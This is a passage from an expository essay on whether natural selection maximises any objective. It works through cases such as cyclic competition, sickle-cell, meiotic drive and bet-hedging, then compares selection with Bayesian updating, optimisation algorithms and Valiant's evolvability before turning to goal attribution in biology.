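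Other landscapes have no short cuts. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studied a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K other genes. Even when K is two, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. If the path doubled in length with every ten genes added, a hundred more genes would make it about a thousand times longer. He also proved that, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in a reasonable time on every such landscape. Kaznatcheev and Volgering have since built a landscape on which no uphill climber can reach a peak in a reasonable time from one chosen starting point, although no interaction in it involves more than three genes.

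These results describe the worst case. In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, Kaznatcheev (2019) proposes candidates for hard landscapes in nature, from single genes to complex organisms, but says that how common they are is an open empirical question. If they are common, MAX-A and MAX-C are of little use, because they describe resting points that populations never reach. The results don't affect MAX-B, because every step on these paths raises fitness. A population that climbs forever without reaching a resting point still has an objective, in the sense of a quantity that selection keeps raising.

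### Present rivals and all rivals

A more serious difficulty arises when an organism's fitness depends on which type it meets. Suppose organisms of three types meet in random pairs, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. An organism has a fitness of 1.2 when it meets the type it beats, 0.8 when it meets the type that beats it and 1.0 when it meets its own type. In a population of B, a mutant A has a fitness of about 1.2 and takes over. A mutant C then takes over from A, and a mutant B from C.

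No score given to each type can be what selection raises here, and the proof is short. Write s(A), s(B) and s(C) for the scores, and suppose that selection always replaces a type with one that has a higher score. Since A replaces B, s(A) > s(B). Since B replaces C, s(B) > s(C). Since C replaces A, s(C) > s(A). Putting these together gives

s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A)

and no number is greater than itself. So there are no such scores.

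The proof works whatever the scores measure. It also covers any quantity that depends only on the make-up of the population, including mean fitness. The population goes from all B to all A to all C and back to all B, so any such quantity must end at the value it started with and can't rise at every takeover. With the numbers above, mean fitness is 1.0 throughout, because whatever one member of a pair gains, the other loses. In the Price equation for fitness, the variance is positive whenever the types differ in fitness, and the transmission term cancels it exactly.

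Conversely, if there are finitely many types and their victories never form a circle, we can rank them so that each type beats only types below it, and use each type's rank as its score. So whether a global scale exists is a factual question about the organisms.

Selection can take a population in circles. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males seize territory from blue males, yellow males sneak matings on the large territories of orange males, and blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. Barry Sinervo and Curt Lively reported in 1996 that the three colours had taken turns at being the most common. Birch uses such cycles to argue against MAX-D, the claim that selection reliably moves populations towards the best individual traits, and they also refute MAX-B. They do little to weaken the two claims about resting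 points, since a population that keeps cycling never reaches one.

Because of competition, selection can also lead a population to the worst trait to have. Suppose an island can feed 1,000 birds with medium beaks, which eat the most common seeds, but only 900 with small beaks or 900 with large ones. A population with small beaks will evolve towards medium ones, and then all 1,000 birds will compete for the same seeds. Suppose also that a medium-beaked bird reduces a small-beaked bird's food only 80% as much as another small-beaked bird would. A rare small-beaked bird then faces the equivalent of 800 competitors on an island that can feed 900 of its type, so small beaks become more common. The same arithmetic applies to large beaks. Medium beaks now have lower fitness than smaller or larger ones, and the population may split in two, which theorists call evolutionary branching.

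Birch notes that populations near a branching point move towards it, so it is stable in the ordinary sense, even though it is a fitness minimum. Branching points therefore refute both MAX-A and MAX-C if "stable" is used in this sense. But almost any nearby mutant can invade a population at a branching point, so these points are not counterexamples if "stable" also requires resisting new mutants.

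An organism's rivals include other species, and these evolve too. Lewontin describes the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay where she is. If selection steadily improved the fit between organisms and their surroundings, older groups should be less likely to die out. Van Valen's data on groups including sea urchins and bivalves showed a roughly constant risk of extinction, however old the group was. This suggests that improvements don't add up to longer survival. It doesn't prove that selection improves nothing, because the data would look the same if changes in the rest of the world exactly cancelled each improvement.

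### Genes, organisms and populations

A variant can spread without benefiting the population. Lewontin imagines 100 insects whose numbers are limited by their food supply. A mutation doubles the number of eggs its carriers lay but doesn't help them use food any better. If one insect has it at the start, its descendants are in the majority after seven generations and eventually replace all the others. There are still 100 adults, and the only difference is that twice as many young die before adulthood. If the mutation had instead doubled how efficiently its carriers used food, it would also have taken over, but the population would have grown to 200. Selection acts in both cases, and in the prisoner's dilemma it left the population worse off, so we can't tell whether a population has benefited just from knowing that a variant spread by selection.

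With sexual reproduction, even the individuals may fail to do their best, because organisms pass on genes one at a time and not as whole sets. This is why sickle-cell anaemia persists. Take the fitnesses used earlier (0.9, 1.0 and 0.2 for no, one and two sickle-cell copies), and let q be the share of all copies that are sickle-cell. Mating is random, so the other copy in the same person is also sickle-cell with probability q. The average fitness of a person carrying a given copy is

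ordinary copy: 0.9(1 − q) + 1.0q

sickle-cell copy: 1.0(1 − q) + 0.2q

The two are equal when q is one ninth, the 11% given earlier. Selection then stops changing q, although 80% of newborns lack the fittest genotype.

If the population starts with equal numbers of the two versions of the gene, half of newborns have the fittest genotype and mean fitness is 0.775. Selection raises mean fitness to 0.911 but reduces the share of newborns with the fittest genotype to 20%. Sickle-cell anaemia therefore counts against MAX-C and MAX-D, at least in the short run, and is fully consistent with MAX-A and MAX-B.

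Moran's result, by contrast, undermines the claims about mean fitness. A simpler case than his shows how mean fitness can fall. Suppose one gene has versions A and a, another has versions B and b, and an organism has a fitness of 1.0 if it carries both versions of both genes, and 0.8 otherwise. If all sperm and eggs are AB or ab, in equal numbers, half of the offspring carry both versions of both genes, and mean fitness is 0.9. When these offspring breed, however, recombination (the reshuffling of genes in making sperm and eggs) also produces Ab and aB. If the genes are on different chromosomes, mean fitness drops to 0.86 in one generation and settles at 0.85, with all four combinations equally common. The population then stays there, even though mean fitness would rise if AB and ab became equally more common and Ab and aB equally rarer, or the reverse.

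MAX-A fails because this stable point isn't even a local maximum. A defender of MAX-B could attribute the fall in mean fitness to recombination and say that selection was still pushing it upward. Birch replies that in models like Moran's, only selection changes gene frequencies, and mean fitness falls anyway. His reply seems right about sexual organisms, in which selection never works without recombination. But it matters less if the claim is only that selection tends to raise mean fitness, a tendency other processes may outweigh.

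House mice carry a gene complex for which this defence is no help. A male with one copy of a version called the t-haplotype passes it to 90% or more of his offspring instead of half, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. Biologists call this kind of cheating meiotic drive. Many forms of t kill any embryo that inherits two copies. Suppose that males pass t on 90% of the time and females half the time, and that a single copy does its carrier neither good nor harm. When t is rare, carriers become 40% more common each generation. If a share m of a male carrier's offspring receive t, the share of adults carrying it settles at

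h = 1 − √(1/m − 1)

When m is 0.9, two thirds of adults carry t. Both parents pass it on in a fifth of conceptions (⅔ × 0.9 × ⅔ × ½), and those embryos die. Mean survival falls from 100% to 80% and stays there.

Meiotic drive counts against all four claims. Mean fitness falls and settles below its maximum, and individuals don't gain either, because t is useless to its carriers and kills some of their young. Grafen's proofs exclude such genes by assumption. Birch mentions work that extends the idea of a maximising agent from organisms to genes. One can still describe t as maximising its own transmission, but this adds little to the fact that a variant which leaves more copies becomes more common.

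Wild mice carry t less often than this model predicts. Lewontin argued in 1962 that small groups of mice die out when t becomes too common in them. If so, selection between groups holds back a gene that selection between sperm favours, and neither the gene nor the group reaches its best outcome.

### Success now and success later

Suppose one type of plant has a fitness of 2.0 in wet years and 0.4 in dry ones, and a competing type always has a fitness of 1.0. Wet and dry years are equally common and affect every plant at once. The variable type declines even though its average fitness is 1.2, because growth multiplies from year to year. One wet and one dry year, in either order, multiply its numbers by 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8. Its long-run growth rate is the geometric mean of its yearly fitnesses, √(2.0 × 0.4), or about 0.89 a year. After ten wet and ten dry years, a thousand plants of the variable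 type have become 107, while a thousand of the constant type are still a thousand.

The expected number of variable plants after 20 years is nevertheless about 38 times the original number (1.2 to the power of 20), because a few lucky runs of wet years would produce enormous populations that raise the average. The variable type has only about one chance in four of being ahead after 20 years, and about one in thirty-five after 200. Defining fitness as the expected number of descendants therefore leads to the wrong prediction about which type will win. Grafen's measure, expected fitness relative to the population average, leads to the same error when the variable type is rare, because its value for that type is also about 1.2.

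A plant that spreads its risk can beat both. Suppose half of its seeds germinate each year and half stay safely in the ground. Its fitness is 1.5 in wet years and 0.7 in dry ones. The ordinary average is only 1.1, but the geometric mean is 1.02, so its population slowly grows.

This case refutes the claim that selection maximises average fitness, but someone who thinks selection has an objective can substitute long-run growth, which selection does raise among these plants. That substitute fails in general, because rivals can still beat one another in a circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) and genes can still bias meiosis in their own favour.

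Selection is also less able to raise long-run success when the benefit comes many generations after the harm. A high mutation rate does harm at once, because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, but it may eventually supply the mutation that takes a lineage to a higher fitness peak. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* found that in simulated evolution on rugged landscapes, mutation rates usually evolved to a low value that was bad for long-term adaptation. Engineers who use evolution to solve problems on computers had already found that letting mutation rates evolve along with the solutions worked on toy problems but not on complex ones.

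Selection can sometimes favour traits whose benefits come generations later, though. Van Cleve describes a model in which the environment switches between two states every 50 generations, and mutation switches organisms between the forms suited to each. Selection favours a mutation rate of about one in 50 if the gene controlling the rate is always inherited with the gene it mutates. If recombination separates the two, the favoured rate falls, eventually to zero, because the lineage harmed by the mutations must also be the one that benefits from them.

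### What defenders can keep

Hammerstein's streetcar theory treats the sickle-cell mixture as a temporary stop. The same explanation can also apply to branching points and to the resting point in the recombination example, which would end if a gene arose that gave every carrier a fitness of 1.0. Even the t-haplotype may be a temporary stop, since a gene elsewhere in the genome that restored fair transmission would save its carriers' embryos.

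Not every population will have reached the terminus. Eshel and Feldman expected a population in a newly colonised habitat to be near a temporary stop instead. Birch adds that the theory doesn't support MAX-D, because it identifies a special end state but doesn't show that populations reliably reach it. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with the payoffs used above, there is no terminus because no strategy is evolutionarily stable.

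If selection reaches an end point, it is a Nash equilibrium, so behavioural ecologists can still picture individuals as maximisers, each making the best response to the others. That doesn't give the process an objective, because which trait is best depends on what the rest of the population is doing, and that changes as selection acts. Birch accepts that this may be unavoidable when fitness depends on frequency.

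A reader of the online dialogue *Evolution is an observation, not a process* suggested that selection may optimise an objective that changes slowly. This describes a population following a drifting climate well. It fits the lizards less well, because the population's approach causes the target to move, at about the same speed. And if an objective can change in any way at all, every process has one.

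The best reply is probably Birch's own, which gives up on a universal principle and looks for conditional ones. A biologist would start with a particular problem that organisms might solve, and ask which kinds of mating, social interaction, mutation and genetic architecture would lead selection to produce a solution. Ewens similarly suspected that the old reading of Fisher's theorem, on which mean fitness increases, might give more biological insight than the modern one, even though the old reading is true only under restricted conditions.

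Lewontin, a severe critic of adaptationism, offers two conditions of this kind. Fish have fins, whales have flukes, penguins have paddles and sea snakes have flattened bodies, so unrelated animals have evolved similar ways to swim. He thinks this would be impossible without what he calls continuity and quasi-independence. Continuity means that a small change in a trait has only small effects on how the animal fares in its surroundings, so a slightly different fin doesn't suddenly attract new predators. Quasi-independence means that a trait can change in many ways, some of which don't disturb the rest of the body. A fin can then improve gradually without making the animal worse off in other ways.

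Conditional principles limit what biologists can conclude from optimality models. Birch thinks a model that correctly predicts an animal's behaviour should count as a serious hypothesis about how the behaviour evolved, but not yet as knowledge. To know, biologists would also have to find out whether the genes behind the behaviour allow selection to optimise it, and they don't have the data for most traits in most species.

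## The case that selection is a form of learning

Birch wants to know which kinds of population and environment lead selection to solve a given problem. Statisticians and computer scientists ask similar questions about methods of learning, and since 2009 several have argued that selection is one of these methods. If they are right, a population should get better at something, and we should be able to use learning theory to identify what that is.

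### Bayes' rule and the replicator equation

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise one's confidence in competing hypotheses when new evidence arrives. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. One multiplies this by the likelihood, which is the probability the hypothesis gave to the evidence, and then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

new P(Hᵢ) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

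The replicator equation for one generation is pᵢ′ = pᵢ × wᵢ / w̄, where pᵢ is the share of type i in the population, wᵢ is its fitness and w̄ is the population's mean fitness. Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), independently noticed that this is the same formula as Bayes' rule.

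| Selection | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| A type's share of the population | Prior probability of a hypothesis |
| Its fitness | Likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis |
| Mean fitness | Overall probability of the evidence |
| Its share in the next generation | Probability after the evidence |

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. If it lands heads once, the probability that it is biased rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55, or 54.5%. Type 1 reached the same share after one generation in the two-type example, where the fitnesses were 1.2 and 1.0. The results match because the fitnesses have the same ratio as the probabilities of heads, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the ratio affects the result. After ten heads in a row the probability is 86%, which was type 1's share after ten generations.

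### What the population learns

The comparison with learning is more useful when the environment varies, as it did for the plants in wet and dry years, because a constant environment would not test it much.

Suppose 60% of years are wet, and each plant makes some seeds that can grow only in wet years and others that can grow only in dry years. A seed leaves two descendants if it gets the right kind of year and none otherwise. A plant type's fitness in a wet year is then twice the share of its seeds that suit wet years.

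| Seeds for wet years | Fitness in a wet year | Fitness in a dry year | Ordinary average | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 60% type wins, although the 90% type has the highest average fitness. We can read each type's mixture of seeds as a forecast, and the type whose forecast matches the climate wins. In this sense the population learns how often it rains. No plant needs information about the weather, because the information is in which type survived.

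Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, give the general formula. If a type's fitness in each state of the environment is a constant α times the probability that its "forecast" gives to that state, then

long-run growth rate = ln α − H − D

H is the entropy of the environment, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and is the same for every type. D is the divergence between the type's forecast and the true frequencies, and is zero when they match. Selection therefore favours the type with the lowest D. Bettencourt and colleagues go further and say that the governing principle of natural selection is to maximise information about the environment.

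If no available type matches the climate, selection favours the one that comes closest. With only a 90% type and a 10% type, the 90% type would take over, if the population survived. Shalizi proves the corresponding result for Bayes' rule. Under certain conditions, probability concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the process that produced the data, even when every hypothesis is wrong.

Harper measures progress differently, by how far the population is from the state where it will settle. If x̂ᵢ is type i's share in that final state, the distance is

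Σ x̂ᵢ log₂(x̂ᵢ / xᵢ)

In the two-type example the final state is all type 1, so the distance is log₂ of one over type 1's share. It falls from 1 bit to 0.87 after one generation and 0.22 after ten. Harper shows that the distance falls every generation near any evolutionarily stable mixture, even when fitness depends on the mix of types.

This result is weaker than it may seem. In the prisoner's dilemma, the final state is universal defection. As defectors go from 10% to 15.9% of the population, the distance to that state falls from 3.3 bits to 2.7, so the population is "learning" to defect, but its mean fitness falls as well. We also can't calculate the distance before we know where the population will settle, and any process that settles somewhere gets closer to that place by some measure.

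### Where the comparison with Bayes breaks down

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero times anything is zero. Likewise, under the replicator equation, a type that is absent from the population stays absent. Shalizi says in the blog post *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009) that the equation covers selective retention but leaves out blind variation, the other half of Darwin and Wallace's mechanism.

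This also explains why the learning results can sound better than those for real populations. In Shalizi's theorems, the population reaches the highest peak of long-run fitness, not just the nearest one, but the theorems assume that every type is present from the start. In the earlier example, where a population was stuck at ab although AB was fitter, the difficulty was getting AB to appear at all.

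Mutation brings in new types, but it changes the formula. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that selection with mutation matches a different kind of inference, in which the truth may change between observations. Suppose that 1% of the offspring of each type in the two-type example mutate into the other. Type 1 then levels off at about 94% instead of approaching 100%. A Bayesian's confidence in the corresponding hypothesis would level off at the same percentage if he thought there was a 1% chance at each step that the true hypothesis had switched. In a fixed environment that belief would be mistaken, but mutation continues whether or not the environment changes.

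*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* therefore drops the comparison with Bayesian learning and treats every mutation as a small experiment. The mutant offspring receives the treatment, its parent is the control, and selection keeps treatments that do no harm. This handles mutation better, but it assumes that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on which mutations others carry, so it needs an extension to cover cases like the prisoner's dilemma.

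The comparison with Bayes has the same problem. A likelihood depends on the hypothesis and the evidence, not on how many people believe the hypothesis. Harper and Shalizi both point out that Bayes' rule is therefore the special case of the replicator equation in which fitness does not depend on frequency. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the "evidence" for A weakens as A becomes common. With the payoffs used earlier, a population near an equal mixture of the three moves slightly further from it every generation. The population isn't converging on a truth about its environment, because that environment consists mostly of the other organisms.

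Sharing a formula also proves little by itself. If two accounts start with £100 each, and one pays 20% interest a year while the other pays nothing, the first holds 54.5% of the money after a year and 86% after ten. These are the same numbers as before, but nobody thinks the accounts are learning. As *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* notes, the replicator equation describes the shares of any set of quantities that grow in proportion to their size.

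Two processes with the same equation may behave differently. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, by Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, compares a model of selection, a model of imitation and a learning algorithm. All three become the replicator equation when their steps are very small. With larger steps, they can behave in drastically different ways, even in games with only two strategies.

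None of this refutes Bettencourt and colleagues where their assumptions hold. They acknowledge that the mapping is exact only for selection among asexual types, without mutation or drift. In such a population, if the environment doesn't react to it, selection does have an objective, namely long-run growth. That case seems too narrow to supply a governing principle for natural selection as a whole.

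### Frank's law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, looks for something more general than Bayes' rule. He starts from the Price equation, which allows for imperfect copying. If we scale fitness so that its average is one, the change in the average of a trait θ is

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

In the wolf example, let f stand for the slope of the straight line that best predicts a wolf's fitness from its leg length. By the definition of that line, the covariance between fitness and leg length equals f times the variance in leg length. If the variance is 4 square centimetres and each extra centimetre raises fitness by 5%, selection lengthens the average leg by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 centimetres. Frank calls the slope the force and the variance the metric, written M. The metric determines how much a given force changes the average leg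 length, so selection can't change the average if leg length doesn't vary.

The last term of the Price equation becomes the bias, b. If the pups grow up 0.05 centimetres shorter than their parents on average, however fit the parents were, the bias is −0.05 and the net gain is 0.15 centimetres. Frank then adds random noise, ξ, to get

Δθ̄ = M f + b + ξ

With several traits, f is a list of slopes and M is a table of variances and covariances. Selection on one trait also changes other traits that vary with it. If leg length and body weight have a covariance of 3 (in centimetre-kilograms), the same selection on legs makes the average wolf 0.15 kilograms heavier, even if weight has no effect of its own on fitness.

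Many methods of optimisation fit this pattern. Newton's method searches for the top of a curve in steps equal to the slope divided by the curvature, so the steps are long where the curve is nearly straight and short where it bends sharply. The slope is the force, and one over the curvature is the metric. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, uses a constant metric. Bayes' rule also fits, with the likelihood (scaled so that its average is one) in place of fitness. The variation already present in a biological population sets its metric, whereas an engineer chooses the metric for an optimisation method.

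Frank also shows that the change due to selection gives the greatest immediate gain in fitness of any change of the same length. This is compatible with the finding that populations don't usually take the steepest route uphill, because which route is steepest depends on how one measures distance. Selection takes the steepest route by Frank's measure, in which a given change in a type's share counts for more if the type is rare. The gain is also only Fisher's part of the total change in fitness.

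The law holds whether or not fitness improves, and Frank calls it a notational partition of change. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it holds even as everyone's fitness declines. If we score cooperators as 1 and defectors as 0, the average score is the share of cooperators. When that share is 90%, the metric is 0.09 and the force is −0.657, so the average score falls by 0.059 and the share of cooperators drops to 84.1%.

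Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, also objects that Frank's law lets us label the parts of any optimiser but doesn't establish whether an evolving population could carry out the same steps. For example, the noise isn't derived from a model of genetic drift. Grimmer therefore begins with a large asexual population that mutates blindly, and divides it into lineages. Mutation adds a fixed amount of variance in each generation. To a first approximation, any of this variance that doesn't increase the variation within a lineage must appear as random movement of the whole lineage. If mutation adds a variance of 1.0 and the variation within a lineage grows by 0.4, the lineage's random movement must have a variance of 0.6.

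Grimmer proves that gradient descent with random sampling and many versions of Newton's method faithfully simulate evolution when exactly this noise is added. Adam, a popular optimiser that builds up momentum from past steps, needs some changes first. This is better evidence that evolution and these algorithms are related than a shared notation, because it identifies a population that would follow each algorithm. But Grimmer's fitness function can change constantly, so a population can follow an optimiser's rules without having a fixed quantity to optimise.

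### Genes that play a game

Sex breaks up successful combinations of genes, so sexual populations need a different treatment. In *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014) found a learning algorithm that fits them.

The algorithm is called multiplicative weights. A learner who must choose repeatedly among several options starts by giving each the same weight. After every round he multiplies each option's weight by 1 + εg, where g is that option's payoff and ε is a small number, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. In the long run the algorithm does about as well as the best single option would have done. Papadimitriou (2014), one of Chastain's co-authors, remarks that computer scientists find it hard to believe how many sophisticated problems such a crude technique solves.

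Now suppose selection is weak, so that every genotype's fitness is between 1 − s and 1 + s for some small s. Write each fitness as 1 + sg, where g is between −1 and 1. If versions of different genes combine at random, a version's own fitness is 1 + sgᵢ, where gᵢ is its average payoff across the partners it meets. The next generation's share is then

xᵢ′ = xᵢ (1 + sgᵢ) / w̄

which is multiplicative weights with ε = s. Each gene behaves like a player whose strategies are its versions, and all the genes in an organism receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness. A version succeeds by doing well with many different partners, and not by belonging to one brilliant combination.

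Chastain and colleagues also found a quantity that each gene maximises. With weak selection and equal starting shares, the shares at any time are very nearly those that maximise

Σ xᵢGᵢ + (1/s) × entropy of the shares

where Gᵢ is version i's total payoff so far. The entropy is highest when all versions are equally common and zero when only one is left, so the formula trades performance against diversity. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014) compares this to keeping a diversified portfolio. If one version has a constant 1% advantage over another, it goes from half of all copies to 73% in 100 generations and to 99% in 500. A learner who simply went with the best record so far would have switched completely after one generation.

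Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, confirm the connection between selection and the algorithm and extend it to selection of any strength. But they find two faults in the original argument, one of which is its assumption that versions of different genes keep combining at random. In their example, gene A has three versions, gene B has two, and all combinations start out as common as chance would make them. After one generation of selection and recombination, one combination makes up 9.4% of the population, although the shares of its two versions would predict 8.8%. Selection still matches the algorithm if one calculates each version's payoff from the versions of the other gene it actually occurs with.

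The other fault matters more here. The algorithm guarantees low regret, meaning that a player could not have done much better with any single strategy, given what the other players did. Meir and Parkes show that this guarantee and the quantity built on it follow merely from the population settling down, no matter where it settles. In the population stuck at ab, changing either gene alone lowers fitness, so both have zero regret and by this measure both "players" have learned perfectly, even though the population is on the wrong peak.

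*Game changing mutation* adds that Chastain and colleagues do not show that the population must settle or that its fitness constantly rises. Their theorem elegantly describes how selection works on genes that sex keeps reshuffling, but it does not show that selection is any better at finding good genotypes than population genetics had already implied.

### Generalising and overfitting

A good learner can generalise. A student who has learned to add, for example, can add numbers she has never seen. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argue that evolution can generalise in a similar way. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* reports their view that more complex evolving systems have a greater capacity to learn.

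The argument depends on how organisms develop. Suppose a species has lived through periods that favoured long legs and others that favoured short ones, but front and hind legs always had to match. Selection can then favour genes that control the growth of all four legs together, because lineages with such genes adapt faster whenever conditions change. If a new environment later favours legs longer than any before, most new mutants will already have matching legs. Mutations still arise regardless of what the new environment requires, but past selection has shaped which variants they tend to produce.

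This answers part of the objection that Bayes' rule can't create hypotheses, and it doesn't depend on a resemblance between two formulas. But selection can't favour shared control of the legs for its future usefulness. Shared control must already have been useful in lineages that kept the relevant genes, and it will help in a new environment only if that environment resembles the old ones in the right way. If the new environment favours short front legs and long hind legs, the same developmental system will hinder adaptation.

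Learners can also fail by fitting their experience too closely, which statisticians call overfitting. Shalizi describes a hypothesis that contains a copy of the first 13,127 observations and predicts that they will repeat forever. It outperforms every hypothesis that doesn't copy the data until the observations fail to repeat, and by then another hypothesis contains a copy of twice as many.

In *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025), Rappeport and Nitzan looked for the same failure in simulated populations. Their "organisms" are rules that turn a cue, such as temperature, into a trait. More complex rules have more adjustable parameters. In each generation, all the rules receive the same random cue, and a rule's fitness depends on how close its trait comes to the ideal one, plus some noise. The simulation has 2,000 rules at each level of complexity and no mutation.

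In any single generation, the fittest rule usually came from the most complex class. Yet the class that took over was typically the one as complex as the environment's own rule. The complex classes kept producing different winners, each of which had been lucky with that generation's cue and noise. Rappeport and Nitzan explain this with a formula:

fitness of a class = fitness of its best member × (that member's share of the class before selection / its share after)

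If the best member has a fitness of 1.5 and grows from 10% to 15% of its class, the class has a fitness of only 1.0. A big jump in the current winner's share means the rest of the class did badly. Classes that were too simple also lost, because even their best rules could not match the environment.

So selection can work against needless complexity even when that complexity takes no extra resources to maintain. Simple rules did best early in a run, however, because a random simple rule tends to be less wrong than a random complex one. Rappeport and Nitzan also found that frequent changes of environment favour simpler organisms. Their model doesn't explain where complex rules come from, because every rule is present at the start.

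### Valiant's evolvability

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant dealt directly with the search for new variants. In *Evolvability* (2009) he asked which behaviours blind mutation and selection could produce in a reasonable time. His definition has four parts:

- An ideal function gives the best response to every possible combination of conditions.
- An organism's performance is how often its own response agrees with the ideal one, minus how often it disagrees, over the conditions it meets.
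- In each generation mutation produces a limited number of variants. Selection picks among those that perform noticeably better, or among those that do about as well if none is better.
- A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting point, with numbers of generations and variants that grow only moderately as the problem gets larger.

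"Moderately" means polynomially. Doubling the number of conditions might multiply the work by eight or sixteen, but it must not square it.

Some behaviours evolve easily. Suppose an animal should flee only if it both hears a rustle and smells a fox. It can also see whether the sun is out, which is irrelevant. Each of these three conditions is present half the time, independently of the others. An animal that flees whenever the sun is out is right 50% of the time. If it also requires a rustle, it is right 75% of the time, and if it then requires the smell as well, it is right 87.5% of the time. Dropping the sun condition brings it to 100%. Each step is a small change that improves accuracy enough for selection to favour it. Valiant proved that rules of this kind, which require several conditions together, are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common.

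Selection cannot reliably find other behaviours. Suppose there are 50 signals, and the animal should flee only if an odd number of signals in a particular set are present. An animal that applies this rule to the wrong set, even one missing only a single signal, is right exactly half of the time. There are about a quadrillion possible sets, and any single way of responding to the signals, however complicated, can be right more than 50.5% of the time for at most 10,000 of them. Selection therefore has almost no differences in success to act on, and the population would have to find the right set by luck.

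A learner who can examine individual cases avoids this problem, because he can set up equations from a few hundred examples of signals and correct responses and work out the set. Selection uses only overall success, and Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability in Valiant's sense is equivalent to learning from that kind of information alone. This is probably the strongest case for calling selection a form of learning, since it includes the search for new variants and identifies a specific way that selection is weaker than other learners.

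But Valiant's model doesn't show what selection is for, because the theorist supplies the ideal function at the start. To show that a class is evolvable, the theorist may also choose how mutation works. Rappeport and Nitzan likewise write the ideal rule into their simulations. Specifying the ideal in advance is reasonable if the best response to a rustle and a smell stays the same whatever the rest of the population does. There is no fixed ideal function for the side-blotched lizards, because their best strategy depends on which throat colour is common. Valiant's theorems are conditional principles of the sort Birch asked for. They show whether selection could reach a target in time, provided that the target exists and stays fixed.

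## The case that goals belong to the products of selection

Valiant had to supply the ideal function himself, because nothing in mutation or selection specifies what a population should become. Many biologists and philosophers conclude that selection has no goal, although the organisms it produces do. For example, a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched, and a salamander that loses a leg grows another. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for this kind of purposiveness. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the word was meant to distinguish it from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan.

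### Organisms as agents

Biologists often describe evolved behaviour as if animals had reasons for it. They may say that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she knows they will die and doesn't want to waste resources on them. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, defines this habit as modelling an entity or process as making a choice to achieve a goal.

In his 2018 book, Okasha distinguishes two ways of attributing goals in evolution. Wilson illustrates both with a cactus in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of the book. The first treats the evolved organism as the agent, so the cactus has the goal of surviving, and its spines are a strategy against grazing animals. The second treats selection itself as the agent, often under the name of Mother Nature, who picks one design over another. Okasha thinks the first is often justified and the second often causes confusion.

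An organism doesn't have to think for biologists to attribute goals to it. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and biologists may say that the bees want to rear the queen's offspring instead. Okasha points out that a bee doesn't literally want anything. The "goal" is only the evolutionary function of its behaviour.

Okasha thinks this way of talking is justified because most organisms have unity of purpose, meaning that their traits all evolved because they contributed to the same end, the organism's fitness. There are exceptions. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y. This benefits the X chromosome but not the fly, which produces far fewer viable sperm. Similarly, a liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp its jaws on the tip, where a sheep may eat it, allowing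 the fluke to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treated the fly or the ant as a single agent would misunderstand it. Okasha thinks such cases are exceptions because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing internal conflict, including fair meiosis.

Wilson doubts that this condition can settle when to stop treating an organism as an agent, since unity comes in degrees. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (small energy-producing bodies inside cells) make the plant unable to produce pollen. Okasha would treat the genes as the agents here, but Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant tolerates its sterility. We could, but it wouldn't help us predict or explain anything. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen, so we can already predict that their genes will gain from sterility if the plant then makes more seeds.

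### Mother Nature

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends treating selection itself as an agent. His "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting what something will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and there is a good reason for this, because the foster parents will then give it all their food. The chick is too simple to have this reason in mind, but its clever behaviour is no coincidence, so Dennett attributes the reason to evolution and says that Mother Nature chose the behaviour for that reason.

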